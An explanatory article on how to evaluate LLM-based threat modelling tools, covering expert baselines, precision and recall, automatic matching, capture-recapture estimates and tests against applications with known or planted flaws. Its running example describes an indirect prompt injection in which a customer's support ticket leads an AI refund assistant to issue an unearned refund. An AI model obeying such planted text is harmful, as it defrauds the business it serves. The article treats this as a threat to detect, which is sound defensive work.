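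Reviewers then examine the tool's other 18 threats and decide that nine are valid and new. The tool now has 21 valid threats, and the reference grows from 20 to 29.

| Measure | Experts' list (20 threats) | Enlarged list (29 threats) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's precision | 12/30 = 40% | 21/30 = 70% |
| Tool's recall | 12/20 = 60% | 21/29 = 72% |
| Experts' recall | 20/20 = 100% | 20/29 = 69% |

The tool's output is the same in both columns, but it now looks slightly more complete than the experts' list. The experts scored 100% at first only because the evaluator measured their list against itself.

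Missing threats affect precision and recall differently. If the experts' entries are valid and the 12 matches are right, the tool's precision is at least 40%, and reviewing the other 18 entries can only raise it. Recall has no such minimum. If a later analysis finds 11 valid threats that neither the tool nor the experts listed, the total rises to 40 and the tool's recall falls from 72% to 52.5%, while its precision stays at 70%.

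The tool's true recall is probably below the original 60%, even though the review raised the measured recall to 72%. The 60% would be a fair estimate if the experts' 20 threats were a random sample of all the valid ones. They probably aren't, because experts and tools both tend to find the obvious threats first.

The 72% is biased in the tool's favour because the reviewers added only that tool's discoveries to the list. A second tool might also list 30 threats, including 12 that match the experts' and nine other valid ones that the first tool missed. Its recall against the enlarged list would be 12/29, or 41%. If reviewers checked both tools' extra threats, the list would grow to 38 and both tools would score 55%. An evaluator who enlarges a reference list should therefore have reviewers check the unmatched threats from every tool in the comparison, preferably without telling them which tool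 produced each one.

*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* used 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats, about 31 per system, and the language models still produced plausible threats that were not among them. Plausible threats may not be valid, so somebody would have to review them before adding them to a reference.

Output can also score well and still be unusable. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) describes models that gave a STRIDE label and then contradicted it in the explanation. A program that scores only the labels would count some of those answers as correct.

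### Whether evaluation is possible at all

Without ground truth, meaning a complete and correct set of answers, nobody can know that a tool finds 72% of all threats to the shop. A buyer should ask any vendor who advertises such a figure which list it refers to. A sceptic could say that the lack of ground truth makes all of these numbers meaningless, but that is true only of this kind of claim.

Most decisions need less than that. The shop can reject a tool that misses the ticket attack without knowing how many other threats exist. Each valid entry in a partial reference is a fair test, provided the evaluator says what the reference covers. People who test vulnerability scanners already work this way. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) scores scanners against records from OSV, a vulnerability database, and warns readers to interpret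 the results relative to what those records cover. A scanner that relies mainly on CVE, a widely used numbering scheme, may score worse because the reference also contains advisories without CVE numbers.

An evaluator can also narrow the question to one that has a complete answer. Mbaka and Tuma ask participants only to sort ten threats into real and bogus, so they don't need to know everything that could go wrong with a GitHub repository. This measures how well people validate threats, but not how well they find them.

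A comparison between tools can still be valid with a flawed reference if the flaws affect every tool about equally. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compares six tools using four human baselines that represent both novices and experts. A ranking that holds across several baselines is more believable than one that depends on a single expert's list. It could still be wrong if every baseline favours the same tool, as the enlarged list did in the example with the rival.

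On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack quotes an argument that benchmarks designed for people are valid tests of language models only if the models misunderstand things in the ways people do. He thinks the argument applies to threat modelling, but when he asks what it means for evaluating the models' output, he answers "I don't know". A model might match most of an expert's list of threats and still make a mistake that no expert would think to test for. This doesn't make scores worthless, but it is a good reason to have people read the output as well as score it.

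The sceptic's case is weakest against studies that measure what changes when somebody uses a tool. *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a coding agent rather than people. The agent built a booking service for tennis courts, and the researchers ran 221 tests that it had not seen. The most common number of failures was 50 when the agent had no explicit security requirements, 42 when it had a general security standard, and 36 when it had a security model of that particular service, including its threats. This comparison doesn't require the tests to cover everything that could go wrong, which they surely don't. The study used only one application, so the size of the improvement may differ for others.

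Evaluators should choose a method based on what they want to know. Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka wanted to know whether tool-generated reports help people act on threats, so they interviewed 15 people, mostly software engineers and security experts, about reports on a healthcare system. Such interviews can show that a report is too vague to act on, but an evaluator has to watch a team's decisions to find out whether a report changes what the team does.

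| Evaluator's question | Method that can answer it | What to measure | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the tool miss things? | Compare its output with an expert baseline and with the known vulnerabilities of a test system | Recall and coverage | Threats that appear in neither reference |
| Does it waste time? | Have experts judge every entry, including the unmatched ones, and time them | Precision, and minutes spent per valid threat | Whether a busy team would check as carefully |
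| Does it help novices? | Give the tool to a randomly chosen half of a group of novices | Valid threats found and bogus ones accepted, with and without the tool | Whether the benefit carries over to their own systems |
| Does it change decisions? | Record a team's priorities and planned countermeasures before and after it discusses the output, then follow up | Decisions changed and countermeasures built | Whether the new decisions are better |

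## Comparing a tool's output with an expert threat model

To find out what a tool misses, an evaluator can have experts threat-model the same system and check which of their threats the tool also lists. Adamov and colleagues note that researchers have usually validated threat modelling this way, often against a "golden standard model" written by one subject-matter expert. The evaluator has to produce this reference before scoring the tool, and decisions about the reference can double the tool's score without any change in its output.

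### Choosing the system and the experts

The test system should resemble those people will use the tool on, and nobody should have published a threat model of it. If a language model has trained on the published answer, a high score may only reflect memory. *ACSE-Eval* (2025), which pairs 100 architectures on Amazon's cloud with expert-made threat models, criticises earlier security benchmarks because many of their tasks risk measuring memorisation instead of understanding. Any public reference has the same problem once newer models train on it. One sign of memorisation is output that mentions a component missing from the description the tool received. The evaluator can also change a design decision, such as moving the £50 refund limit from the refund service into the system prompt, and check whether the threats the tool lists change.

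The experts need to understand the system and how people use it, as well as security. The two teams that Tuma and colleagues assembled at the truck manufacturer each had a facilitator who knew STRIDE, security experts, and domain experts who had worked at the company for about ten years. A panel for the shop would also need somebody who understands language models and somebody who knows how the clerks handle tickets. Without the second person, the reference threat model will contain threats that existing controls already block, such as the changed bank account that the payment provider would ignore, and the tool's recall will fall when it correctly omits them.

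Briefing takes longer than one might expect. Tuma and colleagues sent the teams about 20 pages of material a week ahead and trained them for three hours. The teams then had two three-hour sessions to draw and analyse the system, and a template with fields for the diagram element, the threat category, the attack scenario and the priority. Even so, one team handed in entries such as "The phone can be hacked." A template evidently isn't enough, so a brief should probably also include an example of an acceptable entry and one that is too vague.

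The experts and the tool should also start from the same description. Suppose the experts learn from a manager about the agency clerks who work at Christmas, while the tool gets only the data flow diagram. The experts will list a threat from those clerks, and the tool's failure to find it doesn't measure its ability to analyse a system. The evaluator can detect this afterwards by going through the threats the tool missed and marking those that nobody could have found from the description alone.

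### Keeping the experts independent

If the experts see the tool's output before they write their own list, they will probably adopt some of it. In the earlier example, the experts listed 20 threats and the tool produced 30 entries, 12 of which matched. If the experts read the output first and add five more of its threats to their list, the tool's recall rises from 60% to 17/25 (68%) and its precision from 40% to 17/30 (57%). All five threats may be valid, but the expert list no longer shows what people would have found without the tool.

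Experts may also use a language model to write their threat model. Nearly everyone in Yu and colleagues' survey of penetration testers had used one at work, so an evaluator should expect some unsupervised experts to do so. If the tool under test runs on the same model, its score will be too high. Entries that follow the model's usual phrasing and order suggest that an expert used it but don't prove it. It is simpler to set a rule on language model use in advance and watch the session.

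The experts should also work independently of one another, either alone or in separate teams. An expert who has heard another's ideas adds less to the baseline, and evaluators can no longer use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many threats both missed.

### Merging the lists and fixing the level of detail

Somebody then has to combine the experts' lists, and keeping every entry also keeps every mistake. A majority vote removes the mistakes, but it also removes rarer insights, such as the ticket attack if only one expert in three thinks of it. A reasonable compromise is to keep everything at first and have the whole panel review each entry that only one expert listed.

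*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* used a single reference list of threats to a home-monitoring system, whereas the original experiment had a separate reference for each distinct diagram. One researcher condensed the original references into this list, then discussed it with the other researcher before finalising it. A single list makes marking much quicker, but a threat to a component that only some teams drew has no obvious place in it, and one person's view of what counts as a threat shapes the whole reference.

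The merged list also needs a fixed level of detail. One workable rule is that each entry describes one way in, one part of the system and one harm. The evaluator would then have to split the broad entry "customers obtain refunds they are not owed". They should settle the rule before reading the tool's output, to avoid the temptation to split the entries on which the tool did well. If each matched expert entry corresponds to two or three of the tool's, the list is still too coarse.

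Real output doesn't always fit such a rule. Verreydt and colleagues' slides on the usefulness of generated threats quote threats generated for a face recognition system that stores each face as a *feature vector*, a list of numbers. ChatGPT described the theft of stored vectors. STRIDE-GPT, a tool that prompts a language model for STRIDE threats, described what an attacker might do with an exposed vector, such as work out who the user is or train a spoofing model. These could count as one threat or two. Another of STRIDE-GPT's threats was advice to log all successful and failed login attempts, which is a countermeasure. The evaluator also needs a rule for such entries. Counting them as invalid seems fair, since a reader looking for threats has to discard them.

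### Matching two descriptions

If the experts list 20 threats and the tool lists 30, there are 600 possible pairs. Most are plainly unrelated, and the score depends on the few that might match. Suppose the experts wrote the entry in the table's top row and the tool produced the two below it.

| Entry | Whom or what the attacker fools | Why the attack works | Same threat as the experts'? |
|---|---|---|---|
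| Experts: "A customer puts instructions in a support ticket so that the assistant issues a refund they are not owed." | The language model | The model follows text that engineers meant as data | |
| Tool: "A customer puts lies in a support ticket so that the clerk issues a refund they are not owed." | A clerk | Nobody checks the claim | No |
| Tool: "Indirect prompt injection via retrieved content triggers unauthorised tool calls." | The language model | The model follows text that engineers meant as data | Yes |

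The entry about lies describes ordinary fraud, which better training for clerks would help against, even though it shares 17 of its 19 words with the experts' entry. The entry about retrieved content shares no words with the experts' entry but describes the same attack, because the shop's assistant can call only one tool and the tickets are among the documents it retrieves. A strict matcher might call this a partial match, because the entry also covers instructions in other documents, such as a supplier's manual.

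People who know the system can usually tell such pairs apart by asking whether the attacker uses the same weakness and whether the same countermeasure would work. They shouldn't know which entries came from which tool. Matching by hand is slow, and a study with dozens of threat models needs tens of thousands of comparisons, so many researchers use a program instead.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated Threat Modeling* (Batista, 2025) presents TMEval, a program that scores generated threats against a reference in four ways. The two oldest measures count shared words and phrases. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how much of the generated text appears in the reference, while ROUGE, from automatic summarising, mostly measures how much of the reference appears in the generated text. If they counted single words, both would give the entry about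 lies 17/19, or 89%, and the correct match zero. The third measure, BERTScore, compares numerical representations of words in context, so it can recognise that "refund" and "reimbursement" are close in meaning.

A *sentence transformer* similarly turns each whole sentence into a vector. The evaluator compares two vectors *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Pairs above a chosen cut-off count as matches. Suppose the wrong entry, about lies, scores 0.85 and the right one, about retrieved content, scores 0.55. No cut-off can accept only the right entry, because the wrong one scores higher. A cut-off of 0.7 accepts only the wrong entry, 0.5 accepts both, and 0.9 rejects both.

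*AegisShield* (2025), about a tool that generates threat models, uses cosine similarity as its main measure and, to reduce noise, compares threats only within the same STRIDE category. This restriction would help with the entry about lies if the tool had filed it under spoofing and the experts had filed theirs under elevation of privilege. But if the tool filed its prompt injection under tampering, the program would never compare the two descriptions of the same attack. *AegisShield* warns that some general-purpose transformers distinguish meanings poorly and give inconsistent results, so the choice of transformer can also affect a score.

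TMEval's remaining measure, and the one Batista relies on most, uses a language model as a judge to give scores from 1 to 5 on five dimensions: overall consistency with the reference, plausibility, and coverage of the reference's targets, weaknesses and attack vectors. The judge has separate instructions for each STRIDE category, such as checking for gaps in authentication for spoofing and gaps in logging for repudiation. Splitting the judgement up is a good idea because a competent judge would detect that the entry about lies has the right vector (a ticket) but the wrong weakness. However, the judge assesses plausibility by comparison with the reference, so a sound threat that the experts missed could look implausible. An average of 3.5 also doesn't show the shop which threats are missing.

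A language model can instead make the yes-or-no decision about each pair. This is probably the best automatic option now, since the model can use the system description, which shows that the assistant has only one tool. It may still favour fluent entries or ones phrased like its own output, which matters if the tool runs on a related model. An evaluator can test any automatic matcher on a hundred or so pairs that people have already decided, including deliberately misleading ones like the entry about lies. Other researchers have language models rate threats without any reference, which is a different task with different weaknesses.

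### Settling disputes and calculating the score

Two people should match the lists separately, and the evaluator should report their agreement in a way that isn't inflated by the many pairs neither of them accepts. Suppose each finds 12 matches among the 600 pairs, and they have eight in common. They agree on those eight and on the 584 pairs that neither accepted, which is 98.7% agreement, but they disagree on half of the 16 pairs that at least one of them accepted. *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is 0.66. Kappa is less misleading than the 98.7%, but the clearest result to report is that both people accepted eight of the 16 pairs.

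If each entry can belong to only one match, accepting all 16 pairs instead of just the eight agreed ones doubles recall from 40% (8/20) to 80%, and precision from 27% to 53%. A third person who knows the system should decide the disputed pairs and write down why, because a recurring reason, such as "the tool's entry is too vague to tell", often means that the rule about detail needs fixing. Even then, it makes sense to publish the range of scores along with the final figure.

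The evaluator should also list the missed threats by name and priority. A tool with 60% recall that misses eight minor threats is more useful to the shop than one with 70% recall that misses the ticket attack. The evaluator should run a language model more than once, and should run every tool in a comparison the same number of times.

### Experiments that scored people

Researchers scored people against expert references before they scored language models. In 2014 Kim Wuyts and others evaluated the privacy method LINDDUN. According to Adamov and colleagues, they measured correctness, completeness, productivity and ease of use, and compared the results with those of a panel of privacy experts. A security baseline would have been unsuitable because a security countermeasure can be a privacy threat. In STRIDE, the shop's refund log is a countermeasure because it stops customers from denying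 that they received the money. LINDDUN lists non-repudiation as a threat because being unable to deny something can harm a person's privacy. An evaluator who scored a LINDDUN tool against a STRIDE baseline would count correctly identified non-repudiation threats as errors.

The clearest pair of studies on STRIDE is a controlled experiment with 110 students and its 2022 replication with 45. Both compared two ways of analysing a data flow diagram. In *STRIDE-per-element*, analysts check each element in turn, while in *STRIDE-per-interaction* they check each exchange between elements, such as a sensor sending a reading to a home gateway. The replication's participants were master's students, most of them new to threat modelling, who watched training videos and then worked in pairs during a two-hour class.

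| Average per team | Original, per element | Original, per interaction | Replication, per element | Replication, per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Incorrect threats | 14.2 | 15.0 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Hours spent | 3.5 | 3.95 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Like the original experiment, the replication found no statistically significant difference between the two variants in precision or in correct threats per hour, though per-interaction was slightly ahead in the replication and slightly behind in the original. In both experiments, students identified fewer repudiation and elevation-of-privilege threats than threats of the other four kinds. The only significant difference between the variants in the original was in recall, which the replication didn't measure.

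Failing to find a difference between two methods doesn't show that they perform equally well. The replication tested whether the variants were equivalent, defined as average differences of less than 0.5 correct threats an hour and less than five percentage points of precision. The data didn't establish equivalence on either measure. Many comparisons of tools will be similarly inconclusive. An evaluator who finds 55% for one tool and 60% for another, using two systems and a few runs, knows very little about which is better.

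The marking rules also affected what "precision" meant. An entry counted as correct only if it named the right element and STRIDE category and gave a fitting description and assumption. One pair of students listed 70 threats, of which 63 counted as incorrect. At least one team in each group listed many threat categories without a description or an assumption, so those entries counted as incorrect even where the category suited the element. Some of the low precision therefore reflects incomplete entries. A language model that filled in every field could outscore the students under these rules without analysing the system any better.

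The precision figures in the table are averages of each team's precision. Pooling all the per-element entries in the replication gives a precision of 32% (64 of 199 correct) rather than 40%. Leaving out the pair with 63 errors raises the pooled figure to 44%. Evaluators who test a tool on several systems can also either average the per-system figures or pool the entries, and should say which they did.

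### How tools based on language models have scored

Mollaeefar and colleagues come closest to following the whole procedure. They chose two complex applications that use biometric authentication, which recognises users by a physical trait such as the face. They built their four baselines from the work of novice and expert threat modellers. The six tools generated 56 threat models, about nine each, because the researchers varied the prompts and the underlying models. They matched the threats using sentence transformers, which makes the comparison easy to repeat at that scale.

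The tools' threats were somewhat similar to those that people had documented, but the tools performed poorly against the baselines, especially on expert-level threats. This fits the complaint that language models produce only the obvious threats. The weakness on expert-level threats could also come partly from the matching, because the transformer vectors for an expert's specific entry and a tool's generic one may be far apart even when both describe the same attack. Having people judge a sample of the pairs would show how large this effect is.

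In the benchmark, differences between the tools depended about as much on how they prompted the model as on the model's reasoning ability. Prompting approaches included giving the model several worked examples, supplying background knowledge first, and assigning it a role. Adamov and colleagues read the results as showing that no single prompting strategy is always best. A score therefore applies only to a particular combination of tool, prompt and model, and a vendor who replaces the model can't carry the old score over. Buyers should ask which tool, prompt and model produced the score.

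A study of two applications is narrow, however careful. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* is broader, covering 24 descriptions and 745 known threats. It tested OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet, both as a single agent and as two agents working together. The models sped up the work, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of expert-made threat models. The two studies therefore had similar findings, despite using quite different sets of systems.

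Using several agents instead of one may help, at least for privacy threat modelling. Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise (2026), in *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling*, tested a tool in which several agents imitate a group session with LINDDUN GO, a version of LINDDUN meant for group use. The groups of agents could produce more accurate and comprehensive results than a single agent. Models running on the user's own computers could also do about as well as ones in the cloud, which would matter to a company that doesn't want to send a description of its weak points to a supplier.

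Batista's study is smaller but examines prompts more closely. It used STRIDE-GPT on one application, from a Portuguese engineering institute, with three models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5) and four prompts. The prompts were the tool's own, one that led the model through the analysis step by step, one that showed it generic threats to avoid, and one that did both. The combined prompt did best in most STRIDE categories, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the oldest model, gave the least detail. No combination of model and prompt stayed close to the reference threat model in all six categories. Batista also wrote the reference, the prompts and the judge's criteria, so all three may reflect the same idea of a good threat, and a prompt that discourages generic threats will naturally score well against a reference full of specific ones.

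All of this evidence is ageing. GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 date from the first half of 2025, and the benchmark on biometric systems, also from 2025, includes no models released in 2026. More recent research has mostly addressed other questions. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, from May 2026, tested eight models in 52 configurations, but only on sorting known mobile-network threats into STRIDE categories, which a model can do well without being able to find threats. There seems to be no published comparison of a model from late 2026 with an expert baseline. The low scores are good evidence about the tools of 2025, but they don't establish the limit of what tools can do today. Repeating the biometric benchmark with current models should take fairly little effort, because the baselines exist and the matching is automatic.

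### Estimating what the experts missed

Two experts who worked independently can also give an evaluator a rough idea of how incomplete their baseline is. Suppose one expert lists 20 valid threats to the shop's assistant and the other lists 15, with 10 in common. The first expert found 10 of the second's 15, or two thirds. If the second expert's list is a fair sample of all the threats, the first expert probably found about two thirds of the total as well. The total is then 20 divided by two thirds, which is 30. Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, so about five are missing. In general,

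estimated total = (threats on list A × threats on list B) / threats on both lists.

This is *capture-recapture*, which ecologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked. Software engineers adopted the method for inspections in the early 1990s. Several reviewers read the same design or code separately, and the overlap between their findings is used to estimate how many defects remain. Defects in code can turn up later in testing, which gives the engineers some check on their estimates. Estimates of missed threats are harder to check, because a threat that nobody thought of may never be found.

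At the truck manufacturer, the two teams found 12 and 13 correct threats, with six in common, which gives an estimated total of 26. They found 19 between them and presumably missed about seven. At the second company, the teams' lists of 40 and 32 threats had 14 in common, which gives an estimated total of 91. An evaluator who merged those two lists would have a baseline of 58 threats, missing about a third of the estimated total.

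The estimate is usually too low, because some threats are much easier to find than others. Suppose the shop's assistant faces 50 threats. Eight are so obvious that both experts list them, and the other 42 are obscure. One expert finds 12 of the obscure threats and the other finds seven, and by chance they share two of those (12 × 7 / 42 = 2). The lists then contain 20 and 15 threats with 10 in common, as before. The formula still gives 30, although the true total is 50, because the eight obvious threats make the experts look more thorough than they are.

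Shared training has the same effect. Two experts who learned from the same checklist will agree a good deal, and if neither has heard of indirect prompt injection, the estimate won't account for the ticket attack. High overlap can therefore mean that the baseline is nearly complete or that the experts share a blind spot. Choosing experts with different backgrounds, such as one from security and one from machine learning, makes a shared blind spot less likely. But if each expert covers only their own half of the system, their lists overlap less for reasons unrelated to missing threats, which can make the estimate too high. Something like this may have happened at the truck manufacturer, where one team's variant of STRIDE skipped less important parts of the diagram.

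Small matching errors also matter here. If a strict matcher accepts only 8 of the 10 common threats, the estimated total rises from 30 to 37.5 and the number missed from 5 to more than 10. With lists this short, the estimate is a rough minimum at best, but it is still useful before the evaluator scores any tool. If two lists suggest that a third of the threats are missing, the evaluator should first hire another expert, and keep adding experts until a new one working alone contributes very little.

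## Checking a tool against known vulnerabilities

Experts can misjudge which threats an application faces, so an evaluator may prefer to test a tool on an application with confirmed flaws. Developers build such applications so that people can practise attacking and defending software, and they usually publish a list of the flaws. The evaluator gives the tool only the design documents. After the tool has finished, a person counts how many of the listed flaws its threats describe.

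coverage = known vulnerabilities that at least one listed threat describes / all known vulnerabilities

Suppose the shop builds a practice copy of its assistant with four flaws. The refund service doesn't check whose order it is refunding, support tickets enter the document index unedited, error messages reveal order details, and the refund log omits the amounts. A tool lists ten threats. Three describe the first three flaws and none describes the fourth, so coverage is 3/4, or 75%. The other seven threats don't affect the score.

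The tool isn't given the code in this kind of test, and the data flow diagram doesn't show whether the refund service checks the order. If the shop repaired that flaw, the diagram would stay the same and the tool would presumably list the same threat. Coverage therefore measures whether a tool warns about the kinds of mistake that somebody went on to make, not whether it detected the mistakes themselves. This is a fair measure for threat modelling, which often happens before there is any code, but a tool can score well with warnings that would apply to almost any online shop.

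### ThreMoLIA and the Microsoft tool

Adamov and colleagues used this method to compare Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool with ThreMoLIA, which they are developing with the telecoms company Ericsson. ThreMoLIA stores several threat catalogues, including ATLAS and OWASP's top-ten lists, and combines them with the design documents in a prompt. A language model, GPT-5 in this experiment, writes the threats. Another step uses a language model to remove threats that look invented.

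The two test applications were INE's *AzureGoat* and VulnBank. AzureGoat is a blog on Microsoft's cloud that a security-training company built with seven listed flaws. VulnBank is an imitation bank with transfers, loans and virtual cards. It had 63 flaws, ten of them in an AI customer-support assistant. According to SourcePulse's project summary, *vuln-bank*, the AI flaws include prompt injection, information disclosure and missing authorisation checks. An expert marked a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that lets an attacker exploit it.

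| Application | Tool and input | Flaws covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA, design documents | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft tool, design documents | 4 of 7 | 57.1% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, design documents | 46 of 63 | 73.0% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, with some project documentation | 54 of 63 | 85.7% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, with more project documentation | 52 of 63 | 82.5% |
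| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, previous two results merged | 58 of 63 | 92.1% |
| VulnBank | Microsoft tool, design documents | 35 of 63 | 55.6% |

On AzureGoat, the Microsoft tool missed three common web flaws, including one that lets a user access someone else's record by changing an identifier. On VulnBank, it covered every flaw in session management and in the code that runs in the customer's browser, but none of the ten AI flaws. ThreMoLIA's best configurations covered all ten.

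The largest gap between the tools was on VulnBank, where ThreMoLIA's merged result covered 23 more flaws than the Microsoft tool did. AI flaws account for less than half of that gap. On the 53 flaws unrelated to AI, ThreMoLIA's merged result covered 48 (91%) and the Microsoft tool covered 35 (66%), a difference of 13.

### How far to trust the gap

The 92.1% merges two sets of results, both of which used project documentation that the Microsoft tool didn't receive, so the comparison isn't like for like. When both tools had only the design documents, which is a fairer comparison, ThreMoLIA covered 46 flaws and the Microsoft tool 35. If those 46 included all ten AI flaws, ThreMoLIA covered 36 ordinary ones, so its lead on ordinary flaws could have been as small as one.

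ThreMoLIA also had more attempts than the Microsoft tool, which ran once. Repeating the Microsoft tool should change nothing, because it applies the same rules each time. Adamov and colleagues ran each ThreMoLIA configuration three times and combined the results, but did not explain how. If a flaw counted whenever any run covered it, the merged figure draws on six runs. Running a language model several times is a legitimate way to use it, but it produces more output for someone to read.

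More documentation didn't always help. The configuration with the most documentation covered two fewer flaws than the one with less, although it found four that the other missed. Documentation can also reveal the flaws a tool is meant to find. Adamov and colleagues kept the list of flaws out of the tools' input, but an evaluator who repeats the test should also check the rest of the input. The README file for *Vulnerable Bank Application* (Commando-X, 2025) lists the bank's features and its flaws on the same page, and one of the features is "Password Reset System (3-digit PIN)". Deleting only the section on flaws would still leave the weak PIN in the tool's input.

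GPT-5 may have been trained on material about AzureGoat. According to DEF CON's *AzureGoat* (2022), the application's developers presented it at that hacker conference in August 2022, and INE publishes instructions for attacking it. OpenAI's *GPT-5* page gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 30 September 2024. Adamov and colleagues renamed both applications before giving them to the model, which removes the easiest clue but leaves the architecture recognisable. Prior training is much less of a concern for VulnBank, because Commando-X created its public repository in February 2025, after the cutoff, so the VulnBank results are better evidence. That advantage won't last, since newer models may well have trained on both applications and their lists of flaws.

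INE built AzureGoat around OWASP's 2021 list of the top ten web risks, and OWASP's web list is also one of the catalogues that ThreMoLIA consults. A tool can do well on such an application by working through the same list that the application's builders started from. The shop might still be happy with that, because many real flaws are on the list too. But the score is weak evidence of how the tool would do on a system whose problems are not in the tool's catalogues.

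Some of the flaws also overlap, so they are not 63 separate tests. The 2025 README lists 53 ordinary flaws, which with the ten AI flaws would make up the total. "No session expiration" appears twice. SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, appears three times, as do race conditions, in which two requests arrive together and the bank may, for example, spend the same money twice. Failures to check whether a user may access a particular record appear four times under two names. Three broadly worded threats, one for each of these last three kinds of flaw, could therefore cover ten of the 63 flaws, as many as the whole AI category. Another entry is "Information disclosure", which is also a STRIDE category, so almost any STRIDE analysis would cover it.

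The number of these flaws a tool covers depends partly on how lenient the marker is. A lenient marker might accept "a user gains privileges they should not have" as a description of the support assistant's missing authorisation checks, which could raise the Microsoft tool's score on AI flaws from zero to one or two. Adamov and colleagues acknowledge that this step needs judgement, but they don't report using a second marker or hiding which tool wrote each threat. These safeguards matter more because they were evaluating their own tool. Their results are good evidence that the Microsoft tool's rules overlook AI-specific flaws, but weaker evidence of the size of ThreMoLIA's lead on everything else, especially as they tested only two applications and 63 of the 70 flaws came from one of them.

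### A list of everything scores 100%

The formula doesn't penalise long lists. A program that repeated a catalogue of 300 threats for each of a diagram's 30 elements would produce 9,000 entries. If the catalogue were broad enough, the program would reach 100% coverage and beat ThreMoLIA without analysing anything. At one minute per entry, a reader would need 150 hours to get through the list.

Adamov and colleagues reply that a threat can be valid without matching a known flaw, and they are right. If VulnBank's developer protected one feature properly, an attack on that feature is still a threat, and the tool was right to list it. But this only explains why the list of flaws cannot be used to measure precision. It doesn't make the other entries valid, and reading them still takes time. Adamov and colleagues also point out that ThreMoLIA removes invented threats before anyone scores the output,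 but a language model removes them, and the evidence on how well it works is left to a later paper.

An evaluator can address most of this with little effort by reporting the number of threats beside the coverage, comparing the tools on the first 50 threats each one lists, and having people judge a random sample of the unmatched entries. If one tool covers 46 flaws with 60 threats and another covers 50 with 600, the shop would probably prefer the first.

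### Sorting threats that somebody else has found

Some researchers avoid open-ended lists by giving the model ready-made threats to classify. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* does this with six threats to 5G mobile networks. For each threat, the model had to choose one or more of the six STRIDE categories. That makes 36 yes-or-no decisions, and the reference answer is yes for 14 of them. The study tested 52 configurations of eight models, which differed in prompt format, the use of worked examples and the amount of randomness in the output.

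Here a model that ticks everything does lose marks. The study uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ticking all 36 boxes gives 100% recall but only 14/36 (39%) precision, for an F1 of 56%. One of the smallest models nearly did this, ticking 29 of the 30 boxes in its usable answers and getting 100% recall. The study also multiplies F1 by the share of answers that were usable, which lowered this model's score from 62% to 52%. The best configuration scored 68.75%, with 11 correct ticks, 7 wrong ones and 3 omissions. Only 8 of the 52 configurations beat the 56% from ticking every box.

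Those results are poor, but they come from small open models with one to eight billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the models behind today's leading tools. Further training on telecoms or security texts didn't reliably help. With only six threats, the best result among the 52 configurations was probably partly due to luck.

The test measures whether a model can interpret the STRIDE categories, apply them to a short description, and follow the required format. Some items are easier, though. The description of an eavesdropping attack contains the words "information disclosure", "spoofing" and "tampering", so a model could get three categories by copying them. The description of a man-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker sits between two parts of the network, doesn't include what the attacker does there, so a model has to recall the usual consequences.

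The model doesn't have to find threats in this test. It also doesn't have to determine whether a threat applies to a particular network, because the study treats all six as real. A high classification score shows that a vendor's tool can categorize threats. This helps a team sort a long list, but it is a small part of what most buyers want.

### Planting the flaws

Adding flaws to a real system gives an evaluator more control than downloading a practice application. Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026) did this in *ACaM* to test a program that works out what an AI agent can access and where it can send data. They turned ten real agents into 14 altered versions, each with one or two hidden routes by which secret data could leave. They left the rest of each agent unchanged, including the tool descriptions given to the language model. The routes had three levels of difficulty. In the easiest,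 a tool returns the secret to the language model in its answer, and in the hardest, the secret passes through shared memory or another program before it leaves.

Santra and colleagues also gave partial credit. They broke each route into seven facts, such as which secret leaks, where the program reads it, the steps it passes through and how it gets out. A correct fact earned one point and a partly correct fact earned half a point, and they divided the total by seven. ACaM averaged 0.98. Language models working without its code analysis averaged 0.90 at best, even when the researchers picked the most successful of three prompting strategies for each agent. The models usually identified the secret and how it got out. They lost ground mostly on the full sequence of steps, which they missed 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM.

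ACaM reads source code, so its scores can't be compared with ThreMoLIA's. But the experimental design and marking would also work for threat modelling, as long as the planted flaw is visible in the design documents. For the ticket attack, an evaluator could give separate marks for identifying the ticket, the document index, the retrieval during another customer's chat, and the refund. A tool that only lists "prompt injection" would get partial credit.

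Planting flaws in a system addresses several weaknesses of ready-made applications. A flaw that the evaluator added last week can't be in a model's training data, even if the original system is. The evaluator can also choose the kinds of flaw and how hard they are to find, whereas a ready-made application may repeat one kind, such as SQL injection, several times. The unaltered system can serve as a control.

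The control matters most for threat modelling. Suppose an evaluator draws ten pairs of designs for the shop. In one pair, the flawed design sends closed tickets straight to the index, while in the sound design a clerk first replaces the customer's text with a summary. If a tool lists the matching threat for eight of the ten flawed designs, its coverage is 80%. But if it also lists those threats as unresolved for seven of the ten sound designs, it barely distinguishes flawed designs from sound ones. Adamov and colleagues couldn't test for this with AzureGoat and VulnBank because they had no repaired versions of either for comparison.

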